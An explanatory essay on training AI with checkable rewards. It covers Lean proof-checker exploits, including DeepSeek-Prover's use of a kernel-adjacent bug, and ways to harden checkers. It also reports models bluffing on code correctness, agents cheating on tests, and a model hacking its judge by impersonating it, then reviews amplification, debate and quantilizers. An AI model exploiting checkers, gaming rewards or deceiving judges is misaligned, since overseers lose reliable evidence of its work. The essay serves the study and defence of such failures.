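Nobody can read 17 million lines closely, so confidence in proofs of this size depends on the software that checks them. Training can also teach a prover to exploit flaws in that software, because an invalid proof that passes the check earns the same reward as a valid one.

In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced proofs that relied on a bug in the software around Lean's kernel. Lean has a command that searches its library for a useful result while someone is working on a proof. A finished proof that still contains this command has a gap, which Lean should report, but the bug could suppress the report. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) counts at least three of DeepSeek's published solutions that relied on the bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

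Three solutions barely changed DeepSeek's scores, but training seems to have reinforced the trick. The model's 7-billion-parameter version beat the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems about the sizes of infinite sets. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller version may have learned to exploit the bug while the larger one hadn't. If so, the error became more common because the checker kept accepting and rewarding it.

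A model can retain the habit of using a faulty command after the fault has been fixed. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model with an old version of Lean and found a proof attempt that tried several legitimate tactics and fell back on the faulty command if they failed. The attempt passed a scan for Lean's usual marker of an unfinished proof, but a list of the axioms it depended on exposed the gap.

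Training reinforces use of the command whether or not the model intends to cheat. In an online discussion of the bug, one Lean user pointed out that the command might have looked like an ordinary step in the model's reasoning.

In July 2026 a fault turned up in Lean's kernel when Ramana Kumar, a formal-methods researcher, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd. The kernel accepted the disproof because it didn't check one part of a complicated definition. The same method could have "proved" anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

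Kumar published it on July 25. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The developers posted a fix within an hour, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A new release followed the same day. The fault was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, so someone had to write a program that sent the malformed definition directly to the kernel.

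Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction, according to the September release notes from Lean (2026). Together with the earlier fault and another that Lean's developers had fixed on July 22, that makes five in under two months, all found with help from AI. All five needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter little to a mathematician checking their own work, but a training loop searches for exactly this kind of input.

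### Making the checker harder to fool

The first remedy is to check more than whether Lean reports an error. The tool comparator compares the finished theorem with the original statement, so a prover can't substitute an easier theorem, and it allows only a conservative set of axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest checks during both training and final tests. Another tool, *ProofGate*, looks for banned tactics and tests whether the statement's negation holds. These checks would have caught DeepSeek's invalid proofs.

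They wouldn't have caught the Collatz "disproof", which passed comparator. The July 28 release notes from Lean (2026) also recommend using an up-to-date external checker. Lean now has several independently written kernels, and according to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would reveal alone.

It is hard to make proof checkers fail independently. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's fault because its developers had copied that part of the design. One of the bogus proofs behind the later faults also fooled nanoda, according to the August notes from Lean (2026). If two checkers each miss one false proof in a million, we can't multiply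 the rates and expect both to miss only one in a trillion, because a search can look for a proof that combines their faults.

Another remedy is to plant statements that are known to be false among the training problems. A "proof" of one immediately reveals a fault in the checker. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, proposed this on the Lean community's forum, along with a variant that plants both a statement and its negation and raises an alarm if the prover proves both. However, if developers discard every model that proves a planted false statement, they may keep models that exploit faults in the checker but avoid the planted statements. Another participant objected that a language model might not attempt a blatantly false statement, so the planted ones have to look plausible.

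A language model can also read the proof without running Lean. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's invalid proof to two models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both spotted the gap. But they also rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its compressed tactics. Such a model can flag suspicious proofs, but using it to supply the training reward would bring back the problems of a learned judge. Newer models are much stronger, but the proofs have also become longer.

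A formal-methods researcher and a Lean programmer disagree about how well all this will work. In September 2026, they bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof would pass comparator, attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and turn out to be flawed only after at least 48 hours. Either a subtly wrong statement or a software fault would count.

The researcher and the programmer both expect AI to find more faults. The researcher thinks that growing pressure to train models on Lean will produce exploits too subtle for a quick expert review. The programmer thinks exploits tend to be brittle. The Collatz "disproof" got past two checkers, but anyone who wrote its malformed definition as ordinary Lean code would have seen an error at once. Lean also lets experts inspect a proof in many ways, and an exploit has to look normal in all of them to go unnoticed.

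The programmer's argument is about detection after publication, when experts have time to look. But during training, a run may check millions of proofs that nobody reads, so an exploit that experts would expose in an hour could shape the model before anyone notices it. The two specialists share this concern, and worry that a model trained to get past both Lean and its monitors could also fool people.

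### Tests are weaker than proofs

A program can pass every software test and still be wrong, because the tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, whereas a proof covers every case in the theorem.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu measured how often incorrect patches are counted as correct. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which AI agents fix real bugs in open-source software, and a selection of the project's tests decides whether each fix counts. They found that 7.8% of patches counted as correct but failed the developers' full test suite. Among the patches that passed, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, but on manual inspection they judged 28.6% of the differing patches certainly incorrect. Newer, stronger agents may write better patches, but that wouldn't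 make the tests more thorough.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what such gaps teach a model. They asked models whether a short program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, and a test could confirm this. It could also answer "correct", which no test can confirm. The reward was $b$ for every "correct" and $r$ for every working counterexample. If a fraction $p$ of the model's counterexamples work, then on a buggy program the honest answer pays $pr$ on average and the bluff pays $b$. Honesty pays better when

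$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One of the coding models had $p = 0.735$. With equal rewards, it would get more reward by bluffing, so the reward for a working counterexample has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct". No run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. But with $pr/b$ set to 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy, so raising the reward for finding bugs isn't a solution on its own.

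A real checker also did better than a random reward. In a simpler logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov set $pr/b$ to 0.95, slightly below the threshold. Four runs used a checker, and four others rewarded the honest answer at random, at the model's initial success rate. Honesty fell and then recovered to 68–85% in all four runs with the checker, while all four runs with the random reward collapsed. The checker gave more reward as the model's answers improved, but the random reward rate stayed the same.

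The experiment used small models and withheld the tests that would have checked whether programs were correct. It therefore treated every buggy program as one that tests would miss, whereas real test suites miss far fewer.

Agents can also tamper with tests or look up the expected answers, and current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These are safety tests, so the rates may differ from those in everyday programming, but the range suggests that capable agents can be trained without frequent cheating.

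For some programs, a proof can replace the tests. Lean's presentation includes a theorem that compressing data with a particular program and then decompressing it returns the original. This covers every input up to a size limit, which no set of tests could. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, so a program that stored the data unchanged could satisfy the same kind of theorem. Even with a proof, someone still has to state everything they want from the program.

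### Teaching language models with games

Another way to carry the method over is to train a language model to play games with exact results, which might teach it to reason better outside those games.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game, without tree search. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and received +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. Training made the text of winning players more likely.

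One side of a game may have an advantage, so SPIRAL subtracts the average result for each role in each game. If the first player averages +0.3, a win as first player counts as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on reasoning benchmarks fell.

The full method raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with only basic training, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Training against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, raised the win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5% but improved reasoning less than self-play did. This fits the earlier point that a model stops learning from an opponent it can beat.

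SPIRAL's three games offer little variety, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had a language model invent more. The model writes the rules, but code that it can't modify assigns the rewards and controls what each player sees. A second model then writes its own version of each game from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever differ on who won. This produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three come in 336 variants.

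With so many variants, the model plays each one only a few times, so an average for each is unreliable. GameSmith instead calculates a baseline by combining the average result from the current batch with a prediction based on similar games. In the main runs, the two get equal weight when a variant comes up five times. If the other four results average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3.

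The student first imitated a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing these games, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%.

Molfetta and colleagues used search, which made their method closer to AlphaZero's. They trained MuZero-style players on four board games and recorded their searches as text, including the chosen move, a plausible alternative, a likely reply, and what happened when they replayed these under the real rules. A frozen copy of the language model is given this record, and the model in training learns to match the copy's word probabilities without being given the record. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and the win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%.

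All three experiments used the same small model, and each included a control to measure how much the main component added. The benchmarks differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | 34.0% | 44.5% | 39.7% from imitating a larger model's games, without self-play |
| GameSmith, imitation stage | 45.5% | 62.5% | 60.8% from imitating the same larger model on data without games |
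| Search distillation | 24.1% | 36.6% | 33.9% from learning the moves of a simple rule-following bot, without search |

Much of each gain also appeared in the control conditions. In GameSmith, learning from a larger model gave 15.3 points without any games, and adding games gave another 1.7. In the search experiment, a bot with fixed rules gave 9.8 of the 12.5 points. A model with only basic training may gain a lot from any practice in working through a problem and giving a usable answer.

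None of the three runs AlphaZero's whole loop. SPIRAL and GameSmith have no search to improve on the model's own moves. Molfetta and colleagues use a search, but their expert stays frozen, so improving the language model never improves the search. We therefore can't expect the gains to compound from round to round as they do in Go.

The benefits also shrink in models that already reason well. SPIRAL added 1.4 points to a model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model. Search distillation added 0.1 points in mathematics to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3 points despite having much more room to improve. When Molfetta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the search text directly, its win rate on unfamiliar games fell from 53.7% to 16.4%, mainly because it stopped making legal moves.

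## Can the loop be used where no exact score exists?

Proof checkers, software tests and the rules of Go score a system's work from outside the training loop. No such score exists for a question like "Which bus routes should this city run?" Few people could judge a full plan by reading it, and waiting years to see how it works out would give far too little feedback to train on. Researchers have proposed adapting AlphaZero's loop to such questions by replacing its search, building a game around the question, or limiting how strongly each round selects.

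### Replacing search with more thought

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's policy learns to predict the whole system's decision after a long search. He proposed keeping this part of the loop and replacing the search with *amplification*, calling the current model many times to reach a better decision than a single call gives. The model then learns to make that better decision directly, which makes the next amplification stronger.

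For the bus question, one copy of the model might prompt other copies to work out where people live and work, what each route would cost, and who would lose their current service. It would then combine the answers into a plan.

Christiano hoped this could preserve *alignment*, meaning that the system keeps trying to do what its users want. AlphaGo Zero's loop moves towards a policy that search can no longer improve. If the first model has roughly the right intentions, and extra thought never corrupts them, a similar loop should produce a far more capable model that still has those intentions.

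He thought tree search would fail this condition if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. A commenter on his post suggested that this is because the search maximises a formula, and strongly optimising an imperfect formula doesn't preserve what people wanted from it. For example, a search for the bus plan with the shortest average journey might cut every route to outlying villages, because their long journeys would then drop out of the average. A planner who thought for longer would probably notice the problem, but the search would choose the cuts and the model would learn to propose them.

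Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into an algorithm called Iterated Amplification. They describe it as very similar to expert iteration, except that no external objective defines success. A human splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the human combines the answers. The model learns to give the combined answer without help. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate the human's part.

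The experiments used five toy tasks. In one, the model must work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. A question about 64 shuffles can be split into two questions about 32, with the answer to the first as the starting point for the second. A model that can handle one shuffle therefore needs six doublings to reach 64.

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the human's role, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

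Mistakes can also build up when nothing outside the loop corrects them. The answer for 64 shuffles depends on two answers for 32, four for 16, and so on, which makes 127 answers in all. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is $0.99^{127}$, or about 28%. This estimate is pessimistic because a network can smooth out random errors in its training data, though not an error that the amplified system makes every time.

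### In Go, someone eventually wins

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that tree search works as amplification because someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the policy grounded in real outcomes. Another asked whether the human who answers without help at the bottom of amplification's tree provides similar grounding. The reply was that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play random moves, while amplification has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general.

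His post places this grounding in the wrong part of the system, however. It describes AlphaGo Zero's search as playing a rollout to see who wins, but AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts, and game results mostly enter through its value network. **Amplification has no value network trained on results, so it keeps only the imitation.**

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, argues that measuring a Go program by how often it wins combines how capable it is with whether it is trying to win, a distinction that matters outside Go. A weak program can be aligned because it tries to win, while a program that searches skilfully for positions with arbitrary high ratings is capable but not aligned.

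On this account, AlphaGo Zero's search improves both, because the program corrects mistaken ratings as it plays. Distillation makes both slightly worse, because the network copies the search imperfectly. The loop works because the search improves them more than distillation worsens them. AlexMennen concludes that amplification doesn't need perfect distillation, as long as the next round of amplification can correct the damage. Game results do much of that correcting in AlphaGo Zero, but the human overseer would have to do it in amplification.

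Critics doubt that the overseer could. One commenter called safe distillation the hardest part of the proposal, because a network can imitate good decisions in training without sharing the intentions behind them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers adding regular inspections, in which a human works with the previous model to look for deception in the new one. The inspections would have to catch deception early, because a model that had become deceptive might hide it.

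Hubinger explains that even with perfect distillation, given unlimited data and a network of unlimited size, the model would behave like an enormous tree of humans consulting each other. Its safety would depend on the humans and what they do. It would be capable enough only if every hard problem breaks down into easier ones. If some problems need a flash of insight that no committee can reproduce, the tree won't solve them.

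### Turning a question into a game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to pick a winner without an exact score. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so the model can train by self-play. Neither copy has to defend a lie, and both can give the same answer.

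"AI Safety via Debate" describes AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show its best reply, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also treats zero-sum games as debates, but says that few problems have this form. For other problems, someone has to design the game, and its result is only as reliable as the judge. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

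They support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Replace the human with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, $H$ can answer the problems in the class P. If one debater, Alice, supplies a solution for $H$ to check, this extends to NP, which includes problems like large sudokus that may be hard to solve but are easy to check. If a second debater, Bob, can point out flaws, and the two keep alternating, Alice's answer is right when

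$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

Alice has an opening statement $x_0$, a further statement for any reply Bob makes, and so on, until $H$ accepts her answer to the question $q$. If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

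Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. At each step she has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is lying.

| Range | Alice's count for each half | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
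| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to add Alice's numbers and check that 15 isn't prime. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 challenges are enough.

This works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. Suppose he knows that Alice's total for a billion numbers is wrong but can't count either half. If he guesses each time, he'll find the error about once in a billion debates. This is the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, in which an argument is wrong but neither debater can locate the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that later work on a different format, prover–estimator debate, has made progress on the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses a related worry, that the side with the correct answer may have limited computing power. It shows that, under suitable rules, that side can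 still expect the higher payoff.

Perfect play may also be hard to reach. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Self-play on rock-paper-scissors cycled in a similar way.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar used MCTS to choose which pixels to reveal, taking turns. The judge was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one. This is an easier test than an argument in words because the players couldn't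 lie about the pixels.

### Training and testing debaters

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

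Without a critic, the model learned to hack the judge by inserting text that impersonated it. By 30% of the way through training, the model did so about 90% of the time, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap.

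The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, though, since debate training used a learning rate four times lower and spent half of each batch on the critic.

Debate also gave the model a second way to hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote ever longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, though letting the solver reply partly offset this. They also cite a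 similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a judge, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems without training any of them. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established.

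In the three successful pairs, most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. This is the more useful improvement for training, because overly generous judges did more damage in earlier experiments than overly harsh ones. Rebuttals made no measurable difference here, unlike in the training runs with a weakened judge.

Human judges have benefited from debate too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It didn't improve after they questioned a single adviser, who might be defending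 either statement.

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on a two-way choice is still a poor source of training rewards. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, was 65.3% accurate. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

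For a question like the bus plan, the debaters may not know the right answer, or there may not be one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions of this kind. The result in its title is encouraging if a model's beliefs are true, because honesty would then be persuasive, but it doesn't help if the model sincerely believes something false.

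### Limiting the selection

Amplification and debate both try to produce a better training signal, while a *quantilizer* limits how hard the system optimises a flawed score. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that describes it in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted *base distribution* of actions, such as the ones a person might take. It ranks them by the score, keeps the best fraction $q$ (the top 10% if $q = 0.1$), and picks one of those at random in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

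Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the lower-scoring actions leaves a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer divides the remaining probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$ that the score ignores. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

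$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A $q$-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of its base distribution, whatever the costs are. If one in 100,000 of a human trader's plans would crash the market, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks those plans by profit has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a plan that would. Always choosing the most profitable plan could make a crash certain.

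A quantilizer also gets the highest expected score this limit allows. The best way to score without making any action more than $1/q$ times as likely is to raise the best action to its limit, then the next best, until the probability runs out, which is exactly what a quantilizer does. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar bound. An action can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability at most $nD(a)$, so picking the best of ten samples can multiply the expected cost by at most ten.

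The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary human plans already carry a serious risk, ten times that risk may be unacceptable. The guarantee also assumes that the score mostly errs by overestimating how good actions are. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if actions can be better than their scores by any amount, but worse by only a limited amount, then either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives the best guarantee.

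Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. The ordinary optimisers exploited the flaws in all three, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer did substantially better than imitation of the human demonstrations in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

### What happens to the bound over many rounds

All these guarantees are for a single selection. Expert iteration would train a network to imitate the quantilizer, then use that network as the base distribution for the next round. If the imitation is perfect, the second round gives

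$$Q_2(a) \le \frac{Q_1(a)}{q} \le \frac{D(a)}{q^2},$$

and after $k$ rounds the limit is $(1/q)^k$ times the original probability. Taking the top 10% of the top 10% is the same as taking the top 1%, so several cautious rounds have the same effect as one much less cautious round. The table continues the trading example with $q = 0.1$.

| Rounds | Share of the original plans still in use | Limit on cost, relative to the human trader | Limit on the chance of a crash |
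|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 100 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 times | Certain |

After five rounds, the limit on the crash's probability is too high to guarantee anything. The probability will actually get that high only if crashing the market is among the most profitable plans, but the limit was meant to cover that case. Imperfect imitation could weaken the guarantee sooner. If the network gives some probability to a plan that no human would choose, the original distribution places no limit on how much harm that plan could do.

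Quantilizing each of several decisions causes the same problem within a single task. Three decisions at $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions made in stages by treating the hidden harm as an unknown penalty and choosing a policy for the whole task. The designer could likewise keep the original human distribution as the base in every round of training. That would preserve the bound, but the gains would no longer compound.

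AlphaZero needs no such limit. Suppose its policy gives a winning move a probability of 1%. A 0.1-quantilizer could play that move at most 10% of the time, whereas repeated search and distillation can raise its probability to nearly 100%. If people want nothing from the game except a win, and the moves affect nothing outside it, no move has any hidden harm, so making one 1,000 times more likely adds none. Overrated moves are a separate problem, which game results mostly correct.
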